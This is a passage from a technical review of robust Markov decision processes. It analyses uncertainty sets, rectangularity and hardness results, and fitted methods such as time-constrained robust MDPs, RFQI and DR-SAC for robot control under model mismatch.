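$$V^{\hat\pi}_{P^{\text{real}}}(s)\;\ge\;\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^{\hat\pi}_P(s)\;\ge\;\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal U}V^{\pi}_P(s)-\varepsilon.$$

The sample-complexity theorems prove the second inequality. The first can fail if $P^{\text{real}}$ lies outside $\mathcal U$, and more samples reduce only $\varepsilon$.

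On FrozenLake, Panaganti and Kalathil chose the radius by trial. They computed robust policies for 16 TV radii between 0.1 and 1.6, played 1,000 games with them in the altered environment, and found that 1.2 worked best at every level of random actions. TV distance as they define it cannot exceed 1, so the code presumably omits the factor of ½, which would make the best radius 0.6 under their definition. They could not have found the best radius from draws from the nominal simulator alone.

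## How uncertainty sets differ from real variation in dynamics

An uncertainty set has to contain the deployment environment for its guarantee to hold, but it should contain little else, because impossible environments can lower the worst case and make the policy needlessly cautious. The sets in the sample-complexity theorems usually contain many impossible environments, and when they are built around a robot simulator, they often leave out the deployment environment too.

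### One parameter behind many transitions

Differences between a real robot and its simulation often come from a few physical quantities, such as mass or joint friction. A heavier robot is heavier in every state and under every action. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) lists such shared parameters among the natural sources of non-rectangular sets. An sa-rectangular adversary, by contrast, can make the robot heavy in one posture and light in the next.

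Suppose a delivery robot repeats a circuit with a ramp and a sharp turn. Its tyres are either worn or new, and nobody knows which. Worn tyres slip on the ramp with probability 0.2 but are safe on the turn. New tyres are safe on the ramp but grip so hard that the robot tips over on the turn with probability 0.2. Either way, the robot completes the circuit with probability 0.8.

A rectangular set lets the dynamics on the ramp and the turn vary independently. Its worst case combines worn tyres on the ramp with new tyres on the turn, so the probability of completing the circuit falls to $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If a completed circuit earns 1, a failed one earns 0 and a safe detour earns 0.7, the robust policy wrongly takes the detour, because the direct route earns 0.8 on average with either set of tyres.

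### The price of linking states

Linking the states would remove such impossible combinations but make the computation much harder. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in an earlier paper also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for general convex uncertainty sets, even evaluating one policy's worst case is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem to give a short proof that worst-case evaluation is hard when constraints link the transition probabilities of different states. The problem is to decide whether a tour of a network can visit every node exactly once and return to its start. In the proof, each node becomes a state with a single action, and only the start node gives a reward. The adversary chooses transition probabilities along the network's links, but those into each node must also sum to one. It minimises the reward by keeping the process away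 from the start for as long as possible. With $n$ nodes the value cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and it reaches that level only if a full tour exists. A fast method for this evaluation would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

Evaluating a fixed policy can be hard when the uncertainty set has many degrees of freedom. If three physical parameters account for all the variation, an engineer can evaluate the policy by simulating it on a grid of parameter values. Finding the best policy is still NP-hard in general, even with two candidate transition kernels.

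Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is close to necessary for the robust Bellman operator. If the sa-rectangular form of the operator gives the correct optimal value for every choice of rewards, starting distribution and discount factor, then the convex hull of the uncertainty set must be sa-rectangular. A similar result holds for s-rectangular sets. Using the operator with a wider class of sets therefore requires either a larger state or a further restriction, such as a limit on the rewards.

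### Middle courses

S-rectangular sets can link the transition probabilities of different actions in one state, so that a patch of floor has the same friction whichever way the robot steps, but they cannot link those of two different patches. In the delivery example, the s-rectangular worst case is still 0.64 because the ramp and the turn are different states.

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, tried to link states while keeping the problem solvable. They build every transition distribution from $r$ shared factors:

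$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s').$$

Each factor $w_i$ is an uncertain distribution over next states. The weights $u_i(s,a)$ are known, nonnegative and sum to one. If two states put weight on the same factor, a change in that factor affects both. With enough factors, the formula can represent any uncertainty set, so it does not make the problem easier by itself. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore assume that each factor varies independently of the others, a condition they call r-rectangularity. They give an efficient algorithm for such sets and prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. In their two numerical examples, the resulting policy had better worst-case and nominal rewards than the policy for an s-rectangular set.

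Grand-Clément's later notes offer a different explanation for that advantage. If rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the 2018 model, any policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case value over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing it. This is because, for a given value function, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest expected value, and it is the worst for every state that uses the factor. Linking the states therefore does not weaken the adversary. The gains in the 2018 experiments must then come from the size and shape of the sets compared, not from the links between states. If rewards do depend on the next state, this equivalence can fail, but evaluating a policy is then NP-hard even with a single factor.

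Another option is to limit how often the adversary may act. In the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model, the kernel can depart from the nominal one at most $k$ times along a trajectory. Adding the number of past departures to the state makes step-by-step computation possible again. But the policy needs that number as an input, and Grand-Clément questions how a decision maker who sees only states could infer it.

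### Fixed and changing kernels

A realistic, linked uncertainty set may lose its links if the designer lets the kernel change during an episode. Grand-Clément shows that the outcome depends on what the adversary knows when choosing each step's kernel. If it has seen the current state and action, the problem is equivalent to one with the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original. If it has seen the state but not the action, the equivalent problem uses the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original.

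The same thing happens in deep reinforcement learning. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* that the main robust algorithms describe uncertainty with physical parameters but let the adversary choose new values at every step. A pendulum's mass and length can then change completely from one step to the next.

An adversary that chooses before seeing the state can also gain from changing the kernel over time. In an example from Grand-Clément, a system has two states, A and B, and one action, and it earns 1 each time it stays in place. One kernel always sends it to A, and another always sends it to B. The uncertainty set contains these two kernels and all their mixtures. With a fixed kernel and $\gamma=0.99$, the worst-case value is about 50 out of a possible 100, because even an equal mixture leaves the system in place half the time. If the kernel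 can change, the adversary can alternate between the first two kernels so that the system always moves, and the value is 0. The smallest s-rectangular set containing this one gives 0 even with a fixed kernel, because it includes a kernel that switches the state at every step.

For rectangular sets, static and dynamic uncertainty can lead to different results only if the policy uses memory. Another of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons, one that always pays and one that never does. The player presses a button every second step. Without memory, the best policy is to choose at random, which has a worst-case value of about 24.9 when $\gamma=0.99$. If the paying button is fixed, a player who remembers the first result earns about 49.3. If it can change before every press, memory doesn't help and the value is again about 24.9. Memory also doesn't help against a fixed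 kernel if the set includes mixtures of the two kernels, because the adversary can make each button pay half the time.

A robot's mass usually stays fixed during an episode. A dynamic model, which lets the parameters change at every step, does not account for what the robot could learn about its own mass from its first few steps. The algorithm IWOCS instead keeps the worst-case parameters fixed within each episode.

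### Balls around a deterministic simulator

Divergence balls have a separate problem when the simulator is deterministic. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind most standard robot benchmarks, computes a single next state from the current state and action, so the nominal distribution $p^0$ puts all its probability on one outcome.

KL and chi-squared balls cannot add next states that have zero probability under the nominal model. A ball around a deterministic transition therefore contains only that transition, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes for KL. If every nominal transition is deterministic, the robust problem is the same as the ordinary one, however large the radius. The KL analysis in *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) excludes this case by assuming that every nominal transition probability is positive.

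The earlier two-outcome example shows how the balls behave as a simulator becomes more certain. The good next state is worth 10 and the bad one 0, and the radii are the ones that all lowered the mean from 9 to 8. Only the nominal probability of the bad state changes:

| Nominal probability of the bad state | Nominal mean | TV, radius 0.1 | KL, radius 0.044 | Chi-squared, radius 0.111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
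| 0.1 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.48 | 9.57 |
| 0.001 | 9.99 | 8.99 | 9.79 | 9.88 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The protection from KL and chi-squared balls shrinks to zero, while the TV adversary stays as strong as before. It can move a tenth of the probability to the worst state in the table, even if the robot could not physically reach that state in one step. If that state is a fall, the robot lasts ten steps on average and has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50. For a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, the radius would have to be about 0.0001.

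A total variation (TV) ball with a radius below 1 leaves out a robot that is 5% heavier. If the dynamics are deterministic, the heavier robot moves to a slightly different next state with certainty, which puts its transition at a TV distance of 1 from the original, the largest possible. The ball therefore allows an occasional jump to disaster but excludes the small, consistent change that an engineer is worried about.

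Reversing the KL divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p^0\|\,p)$ does not help much. It permits outcomes that have zero probability under $p^0$, but when $p^0$ puts all its probability on one next state, the ball is the same as a small total variation (TV) ball. A radius of 0.044 then lets the adversary move at most $1-e^{-0.044}$, or about 4%, of the probability to any other states.

Adding noise to the simulator is more useful. If the next position has Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\tau$, shifting its mean by $\delta$ gives a KL divergence of $\delta^2/(2\tau^2)$. A radius of 0.044 then allows a shift of about $0.3\tau$. This is 0.3 millimetres when $\tau$ is 1 millimetre and 3 millimetres when $\tau$ is 1 centimetre, so the shift that a given radius allows depends on how much noise the engineer added.

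### What Wasserstein sets change

A Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around a deterministic next state contains every distribution whose average distance from that state is at most $\rho$, including one that shifts the next state by up to $\rho$ every time. If the value function changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the adversary can lower the expected next value by at most $K\rho$.

The limit applies to the average displacement, so rare large jumps are still possible. With a radius of 1 millimetre, the adversary can move the robot by a metre with probability 0.001 at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one such jump is 63%. A stricter version of the distance rules out these jumps by limiting the largest displacement instead.

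The designer also has to choose the distance between states. A robot's state combines positions, angles and speeds, so this means deciding how many degrees count as much as a millimetre. The theory usually takes this distance as given, as *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does. If the set is rectangular, the shifts in neighbouring states can point in unrelated directions, unlike the shifts caused by extra mass.

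Sample-complexity bounds exist for Wasserstein sets, for instance in *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023). But Wang and colleagues stress that the problem changes fundamentally with the kind of set, so results for one kind may not apply to another. An engineer who moves from TV to Wasserstein to get a more realistic set cannot assume that the near-optimal TV rates still hold.

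### Choosing the radius

With data from the real system, a designer can set the radius statistically, as Wiesemann and colleagues do with a confidence region for the true parameters. A rectangular set needs a larger radius because it has a separate region for each state-action pair, and all the regions must contain the true parameters at once. With 1,000 states and ten actions there are 10,000 regions, and the simplest way to get 95% confidence overall is to require 99.9995% for each. In the two-outcome example, 43 observations gave a KL radius of 0.044 at 95% confidence. At 99.9995%, the radius is about 0.24, and the worst-case mean drops from 8 to about 6.4. Zouitine and colleagues cite a result that, with enough data, certain non-rectangular ellipsoids are the smallest possible confidence sets.

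In experiments, researchers often set the radius by hand. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023, not the later paper by Yang and colleagues) uses a TV radius of 0.6 and a KL radius of 0.8. In the two-outcome example, these would raise the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to 0.7 and about 0.62, respectively. Choosing the radius by trial, as Panaganti and Kalathil did, only works if the designer already has a good idea of how the deployment environment will differ.

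Ranges of physical parameters are easier to justify. An engineer can weigh a robot or measure the friction of several floors, but has no comparable way to measure a KL divergence of 0.044 between two simulators.

### Time-constrained robust MDPs

Zouitine and colleagues start from such ranges. A vector $\psi$ holds the uncertain physical parameters, and one choice of $\psi$ fixes the transitions in every state. The adversary may change $\psi$ during an episode, but only slowly:

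$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L.$$

In the pendulum example, this could represent a rod that gradually wears away or stretches. Setting $L$ to zero keeps the parameter fixed, while a large $L$ lets the adversary pick new values at every step, as before.

The worst case now depends on the current parameters as well as the state, so Zouitine and colleagues add $\psi$ to the state. The adversary's move is a small change $b$ of size at most $L$, and the Bellman update becomes

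$$v(s,\psi)\leftarrow\max_{\pi}\min_{\|b\|\le L}\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s',\psi+b)\right],$$

where the action $a$ comes from the policy and $s'$ from the simulator with parameters $\psi+b$.

They propose three variants, which differ in what the policy observes:

- **Oracle** gives the policy the true parameters $\psi$.
- **Stacked** adds the previous state and action, from which the policy may be able to infer something about $\psi$.
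- **Vanilla** gives the policy only the current state.

The update in the oracle variant provably shrinks errors at each pass and converges to a single value function. The proof covers exact updates, not the trained neural networks, and it gives no sample count. The oracle is also hard to use on a real robot, because friction is difficult to observe while the robot is moving.

Without access to $\psi$, this convergence proof no longer applies, and there may be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state. For the stacked and vanilla variants, Zouitine and colleagues prove instead that a policy's robust value changes by at most $L't$ over $t$ steps, where

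$$L'=\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}L_P+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L_r.$$

Here $L_P$ limits how much the transition probabilities change in one step, measured as a sum of absolute differences, and $L_r$ is the corresponding limit for rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term is $9{,}900\,L_P$. In a deterministic simulator, any parameter change that moves the next state makes this sum 2, so the bound is at least 19,800. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for MuJoCo, since no value can exceed 100.

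The experiments cover five MuJoCo tasks, each with three uncertain parameters scaled from 0 to 1. Zouitine and colleagues added the drift limit to two existing robust methods, RARL and M2TD3, which both train a policy against an adversary. They set $L$ to 0.001, trained every method for five million steps and averaged the results over ten random seeds. The scores below are scaled so that TD3, an ordinary deep reinforcement learning method, gets 0 and M2TD3 without a drift limit gets 1. The first column shows how each finished policy performed against an adversary trained to harm it by drifting the parameters. The other two columns show how it performed on a grid of 1,000 fixed parameter settings.

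| Method | Worst case, drifting | Worst case, fixed | Average, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3 with true parameters, no drift limit | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| Vanilla time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked time-constrained M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle time-constrained M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
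| Vanilla time-constrained RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |

Under drifting parameters, the drift limit helped a great deal. Having the true parameters was not enough, since M2TD3 with them but without the limit scored only 1.39. RARL improved from −0.08 to 1.46, only matching domain randomization. The stacked policy did worse than the vanilla one despite receiving more information, because of the humanoid task, where stacked scored −1.42 and vanilla 4.02. On the other four tasks, the policies with more information did better, with averages of about 3.4 for oracle, 3.0 for stacked and 2.6 for vanilla.

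These scores also depend on how strong the trained adversary was. Zouitine and colleagues checked that its training had converged, but a converged adversary may have missed the worst drift. The adversary used the same limit of 0.001 as the time-constrained training. In a separate test, parameters changed at random by up to 0.1 per step, and the time-constrained policies again did better than the standard ones.

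When the parameters are fixed, the worst-case advantage disappears. Vanilla time-constrained M2TD3 scored 1.02 and the original M2TD3 scored 1.00, with reported spreads of 0.68 and 1.01. On the four-legged Ant task, the time-constrained version scored −0.06, no better than the non-robust TD3.

The drifting test may also be close to a test of ordinary performance. All twelve methods in the study rank in the same order under the drifting adversary as they do on average performance over the grid. With $L=0.001$, an adversary needs 1,000 steps, the usual maximum length of a MuJoCo episode, to push one parameter across its range. The results are good evidence that a drift limit makes robust training less conservative, but they do not show that it protects better against an unknown but fixed mass or friction.

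## Replacing tables with neural networks

A walking robot has too many states for a table, whichever uncertainty set the designer picks, so practical methods fit a function to the values. Ordinary deep reinforcement learning also does this, often successfully. Robustness adds further difficulties, and the theory of fitted robust values consists largely of assumptions and algorithms for dealing with them.

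### A worst case for every pair

The dual formulas reduce the search for the worst case at each state–action pair to a single number, but one number per pair is still a table. For a TV ball of radius $\sigma$ the dual is

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,p^0)\le\sigma}\mathbb{E}_p[V]=\sigma\min_{x}V(x)+\max_{\eta}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{p^0}\left[\min\{V(s'),\eta\}\right]-\sigma\eta\right\}.$$

The adversary moves probability from next states worth more than the threshold $\eta$ to the worst state. In the two-outcome example, where the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the best threshold for $\sigma=0.1$ is 10. The formula then gives $0+9-1=8$, as before.

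The best threshold depends on the state and the action, so a learner can replace the table of thresholds with a second fitted function $g(s,a)$. The term $\min_x V(x)$, the lowest value of any state, still remains. It is easy to find when $V$ is a table but generally infeasible when $V$ is a neural network.

### Double sampling

For a fixed threshold $\eta$, $\min\{V(s'),\eta\}-\sigma\eta$ is an unbiased estimate of the TV expression from one observed next state $s'$. Estimates of the KL dual from a few samples are biased because the dual contains the logarithm of an expectation.

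In the two-outcome example, the multiplier $\lambda$ on the KL constraint is about 12.3 and the true worst-case mean is 8. With this $\lambda$, an estimate from a single next state averages 8.45. The average falls to 8.27 with two independent next states from the same state and action, and to 8.07 with ten.

Researchers call this the double-sampling problem because even a less biased estimate requires a second independent sample from the same state-action pair, and a dataset from a continuous task almost never contains one.

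Some uncertainty sets avoid the difficulty. In an R-contamination set, the next state follows the nominal kernel with probability $1-R$, and the adversary chooses it with probability $R$. The worst-case mean is then $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}_{p^0}[V(s')]+R\min_xV(x)$, and a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of it. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee and Tsukamoto, 2026) uses this set for robust Q-learning in mazes. A neural network takes a description of the maze as input and predicts the initial values, but the learning still uses a table.

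### Robust completeness

Fitted methods learn by regression. Given a current estimate $f$, the learner computes targets that estimate the robust update $\mathcal{T}f$ and looks for the closest function in its class $\mathcal{F}$. If no function in the class is close to $\mathcal{T}f$, each pass adds an error that more data cannot remove. Theorists therefore assume completeness: for every $f$ in the class, some $f'$ in the class nearly equals $\mathcal{T}f$. Formally,

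$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\inf_{f'\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(f'(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}f)(s,a)\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon_c,$$

where the expectation is over the pairs in the data. This is a stronger condition than having the optimal robust values in the class. Using a bigger network can even make it fail, because every function added to the class brings another update to represent.

A class that is complete for the ordinary operator need not be complete for the robust one. Suppose a single number $x$ describes each state and gives the probability of slipping there. A slip leads to a state worth 0, and otherwise the next state is worth 10. The ordinary expected next value is $10(1-x)$, a straight line. With a chi-squared ball of radius 0.111, the worst-case value is

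$$10\left(1-x-\sqrt{0.111\,x(1-x)}\right).$$

This curve falls from 10 at $x=0$ to 8 at $x=0.1$ and 3.3 at $x=0.5$, whereas a straight line between the endpoints would give 8.7 at $x=0.1$. A linear class therefore represents the ordinary update exactly but the robust one poorly. A small TV ball only lowers the line in this example, though with more than two outcomes it can introduce kinks.

Completeness is a condition on every function a network can represent, so nobody can check it by examining only the trained function.

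### Why early proofs restricted the discount factor

The robust operator shrinks the largest error over all state-action pairs by a factor of $\gamma$. Least-squares fitting onto a linear class does not increase the average squared error, but it can increase the largest error. Alternating the two steps can therefore diverge.

In ordinary policy evaluation, this problem disappears if the data follow the policy's long-run state distribution, because the Bellman update then shrinks the mean squared error too. This can fail when an adversary changes how often the process reaches each state. If the adversary can make any next state at most $c$ times as likely as it is under the nominal kernel, one robust update multiplies the root-mean-square error by at most $c\gamma$, so the argument works only if $c<1/\gamma$.

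Tamar, Xu and Mannor (2013), in *Scaling Up Robust MDPs by Reinforcement Learning*, made what they believed was the first attempt to solve robust MDPs too large for a table. They approximated the values iteratively, proved that the iteration converges under technical conditions, including a restricted discount factor, and tested it on an option-pricing problem. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) also restricts the discount factor to prove that its projected robust operator is a contraction. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces*, review such conditions and cite a known example in which the iteration diverges without them, even when the values are approximated with linear functions.

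With $\gamma=0.99$, the condition requires $c$ to be below about 1.0101, which gives too little protection to be of much use. In the two-outcome example, the adversary could raise the probability of the bad state from 0.1 to at most 0.101, which lowers the mean from 9 to 8.99.

### Linear Q-learning without the restriction

*Convergence of Distributionally Robust Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Mandal, Murthy and Srikant, 2025) removed the restriction for TV sets by using a target network, a technique from deep reinforcement learning. The algorithm freezes a copy of its value parameters, fits new parameters to the robust targets computed from that copy, and then replaces the copy. Because the targets stay fixed during each fit, the fit is an ordinary regression and converges for any discount factor.

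One learned linear function gives the values and another gives the thresholds. Each is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and action. After each transition, the algorithm raises the threshold in proportion to $1-\sigma$ if the next state's value exceeds it, and otherwise lowers it in proportion to $\sigma$. With a separate threshold for each state–action pair, this would settle where the value of a next state drawn from the nominal kernel exceeds the threshold with probability $\sigma$. The value parameters change more slowly, so that the thresholds are nearly right when the value updates use them. All the data can come from one trajectory if the policy collecting it keeps visiting every state–action pair.

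The number of transitions needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, up to logarithms, and the exponent comes from a detail of the proof. The threshold rule jumps between up and down, but the available proof techniques need a smooth rule, so Mandal and colleagues replace the jump with a ramp of width $1/L$. The ramp adds an error proportional to $1/L$, and the sampling error in the thresholds is about $L/\sqrt K$ after $K$ transitions. Choosing $L=K^{1/4}$ makes both errors about $K^{-1/4}$, which gives the $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual tabular rate.

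More data cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of features. Let $E$ be the largest amount, at any pair, by which the fitted functions can miss a robust update. This is a worst-case version of the completeness error. It adds

$$\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,E$$

to the bound, and the thresholds add a similar term with a larger multiplier. For $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier of $E$ is 19,800. If $E$ is only 0.01, the guarantee already allows an error of 198, when all values lie between −100 and 100. The discount factor no longer decides whether the theorem applies, but a discount factor close to 1 can still make its guarantee empty.

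The setting also remains finite. Once per target update, the algorithm has to find the lowest value over the whole list of states.

### Continuous states

Li, Hu and colleagues dispensed with the list in May 2026. In their model the designer supplies $K$ kernels, $P_1,\dots,P_K$, and in each state nature picks a mixture of them:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(s)\,P_k(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

The algorithm treats nature as a second player. It fixes nature's mixing rule, estimates the values under that rule, and then shifts the mixture in each state towards the kernels with lower estimated values. While the rule is fixed, estimating the values is an ordinary problem, so the algorithm avoids the combination of robust update and projection that caused the trouble. The proof does not restrict the discount factor or the size of the set. The algorithm computes nature's mixture for a state only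 when needed, so the amount of computation does not depend on the number of states.

Evaluating a policy and finding a near-optimal one each take about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples. No method can improve on that dependence on $\varepsilon$, even without an adversary. If the values are linear in fixed features, the guarantee again holds only up to an approximation error. The number of actions must be finite, and the main text has no experiments.

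This set fits engineering practice better than a divergence ball, since each $P_k$ can be a physics simulator with different settings. Li, Hu and colleagues give as examples a warehouse with low, normal or peak demand and a drone in changing wind. But the set is still s-rectangular, so the worst case can still have the delivery robot on worn tyres on the ramp and new ones on the turn. A mixture of a light robot and a heavy one is also a robot that is light or heavy at random at each step, not one of medium weight. An engineer who wants intermediate values has to add kernels for them, and a grid of ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 kernels.

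### Robust Fitted Q-Iteration

The theory for neural networks and other nonlinear classes begins earlier, with Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*. Their algorithm, Robust Fitted Q-Iteration (RFQI), learns from a fixed dataset of transitions recorded in the nominal environment. With $V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ from the current estimate, each pass does two things:

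1. It fits the threshold function $g$ by maximising the average of $\min\{V(s'),g(s,a)\}-\sigma g(s,a)$ over the dataset.
2. It fits a new $Q$ by least squares to the targets $r+\gamma\left[\min\{V(s'),g(s,a)\}-\sigma g(s,a)\right]$.

Ordinary fitted Q-iteration (FQI) has only the regression, with targets $r+\gamma V(s')$.

A single function $g$ can replace the separate optimisations because it may take a different value at every state-action pair, so maximising the average over pairs also maximises each pair's term. In practice $g$ comes from a limited class $\mathcal G$, which Panaganti and colleagues assume contains a nearly optimal threshold function for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$. Some limit is necessary because, if every pair occurs only once in the data, maximising over a completely flexible $g$ would set $g(s,a)=V(s')$. With two equally likely outcomes worth 10 and 0 and $\sigma=0.1$,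 the estimated worst-case mean would then be 4.5 instead of 4.

Panaganti and colleagues assume a fail state, such as lying on the ground unable to get up, that the robot can never leave and where it earns no reward. If rewards are never negative, this state has the lowest possible value, 0, so the targets omit the lowest value over all states.

Under these assumptions, after $K$ passes over $N$ transitions, the policy's worst-case value is below the optimum by at most

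$$\frac{\gamma^K}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\sqrt C\left(\sqrt{6\varepsilon_c}+\gamma\varepsilon_d\right)}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{16}{\sigma(1-\gamma)^3}\sqrt{\frac{18\,C\log(2|\mathcal F||\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-2\delta$. The constant $C$ measures how well the data cover the pairs that policies can reach, $\varepsilon_c$ is the completeness error, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the corresponding error for the thresholds.

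The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of functions in the two classes, rather than on the number of states. This logarithm is finite for a network with stored weights, but the bound still requires impractically large datasets. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\sigma=0.1$, $C=1$ (its lowest possible value), and each class represented by a network with 100,000 32-bit weights, the logarithm is about 4.4 million, and reducing the last term to 1 takes about $2\times10^{24}$ transitions. A root-mean-square completeness error of 0.01 adds 245 to the bound, although no value can exceed 100. Under the theorem's assumptions, the method approaches the robust optimum as the data grow and the approximation errors shrink, but the theorem does not explain why the method works with a dataset of ordinary size.

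Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, and on the hopping robot Hopper, with 20 random seeds each. In Cartpole, they changed the force on the cart or replaced some of the actions with random ones. RFQI kept more of its reward than FQI and DQN, a standard deep Q-learning method, and did about as well as a "soft-robust" version of DQN. That is a respectable result because RFQI trains only on nominal data, while the soft-robust method trains on data from several models in the uncertainty set and has no guarantee. In Hopper, they changed the stiffness of the leg joints. As the change grew, RFQI's reward stayed almost level at first and then fell more slowly than that of FQI or TD3. RFQI also beat a soft-robust method in Hopper.

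A smaller discount factor may explain the Hopper result more simply than the threshold function does. Hopper's simulator is deterministic, so each state and action lead to only one possible next state $s'$, and the best threshold is $V(s')$. The target becomes $r+\gamma(1-\sigma)V(s')$, the same as in ordinary FQI with a smaller discount factor. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the new factor is 0.891 and the effective horizon drops from 100 steps to about nine. To the extent that RFQI solves its own problem accurately, its robustness on Hopper therefore comes from giving less weight to the distant future. The natural comparison would be FQI with the lower discount factor.

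### DR-SAC

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses KL sets, where a single next state is not enough. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous control. SAC trains a policy network alongside networks that estimate values, and it rewards random behaviour by adding the policy's entropy, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$, to the reward.

Cui and colleagues' theoretical method, robust soft policy iteration, alternates between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation applies the robust Bellman operator for the current policy, in its KL dual form, until the values converge. Improvement then gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. They prove that each evaluation pass shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$, that improvement never lowers the robust value of any state-action pair, and that the method converges to the optimal robust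 policy.

The convergence proof assumes a finite number of actions, which keeps the entropy bounded, but all five experiments use continuous actions. SAC has the same mismatch between its proof and how it is used, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so adding robustness did not create this part of the gap.

The practical algorithm learns a function $g(s,a)$ that outputs the KL multiplier $\lambda$, much as RFQI learns its thresholds. On Pendulum, a small problem where a motor has to swing up a rod and balance it, training took 4.7 minutes with the learned function and 260 minutes with a separate optimisation for each state-action pair. The two versions were about equally robust.

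Cui and colleagues address the double-sampling problem by training a variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that generates random next states resembling the recorded ones. For each state and action in a batch, the VAE generates several next states, and the algorithm averages $e^{-V(s')/\lambda}$ over them before taking the logarithm. This reduces the sampling bias but adds the learned model's errors.

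On some tasks, the robustness may come from the VAE's errors. Two of the five tasks, Reacher and HalfCheetah, run on MuJoCo, whose transitions are deterministic, so a KL adversary cannot change them. A perfect VAE would generate the same next state every time, and the robust update would be SAC's ordinary update at any radius. The adversary can have an effect only because the VAE's outputs vary. That may still be useful, since it resembles adding noise to the simulator, but the protection then depends on how the VAE happened to train as well as on the stated radius.

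On Pendulum, Cui and colleagues tried VAE latent dimensions (the number of random inputs to the generator) of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and found that DR-SAC stayed more robust than SAC between 5 and 20. They also compared other generative models, separate optimisation of $\lambda$, and SAC without one of its value networks. None of these ablations keeps the VAE and sets the radius to zero, which would separate the adversary's effect from that of averaging over noisy next states.

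An appendix bounds the loss from an imperfect model, but is of little practical use. The bound requires the learned kernel to allow exactly the same next states as the true one, which rules out a noisy model of a deterministic simulator. It also contains the factor $e^{V_{\max}/\lambda_0}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value and the proof sets $\lambda_0$ to at most ½. With rewards up to 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is at least $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$.

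### How DR-SAC performed

For each task, Cui and colleagues generated a million transitions in the nominal environment with a trained policy that took random actions 30% or 50% of the time. They trained every method on the same data and then altered the environment. The main results are:

| Task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Rod length changed by 20% | DR-SAC 35% better than SAC |
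| Cartpole | Noise in the observed state | DR-SAC over 75% better than SAC at two noise levels |
| LunarLander | Engine power changed by 20% | DR-SAC 240, all others below 180 |
| LunarLander | Engine power cut by 30% | DR-SAC 9.8 times SAC's reward |
| Reacher | Noise in the observed state | DR-SAC best at every noise level |
| HalfCheetah | Damping of the back joints changed by up to 50% | DR-SAC above 6,300, SAC falling below 5,950 |

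The paper's headline result is the ratio of 9.8, but ratios can mislead here because LunarLander scores can be close to zero or negative. If DR-SAC scored no more after the 30% cut than the 240 it scored at 20%, SAC scored at most about 25. That is a real failure, but 20 more points for SAC would have made the ratio much lower. On HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot and is the most complex of the five tasks, the two algorithms' scores differ by about 6%.

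DR-SAC also trained much faster than RFQI. On Cartpole it took 4 minutes and RFQI took 93, on LunarLander 36 and 238, and on Reacher 32 and 159. SAC took 2, 16 and 13 minutes on the same tasks. Most of the difference between DR-SAC and RFQI comes from the inner problem. RFQI takes 1,000 gradient steps to fit its threshold function at each update, while DR-SAC takes five to fit its dual-variable function. When Cui and colleagues cut RFQI's steps to save time, its performance fell even in the unperturbed environment.

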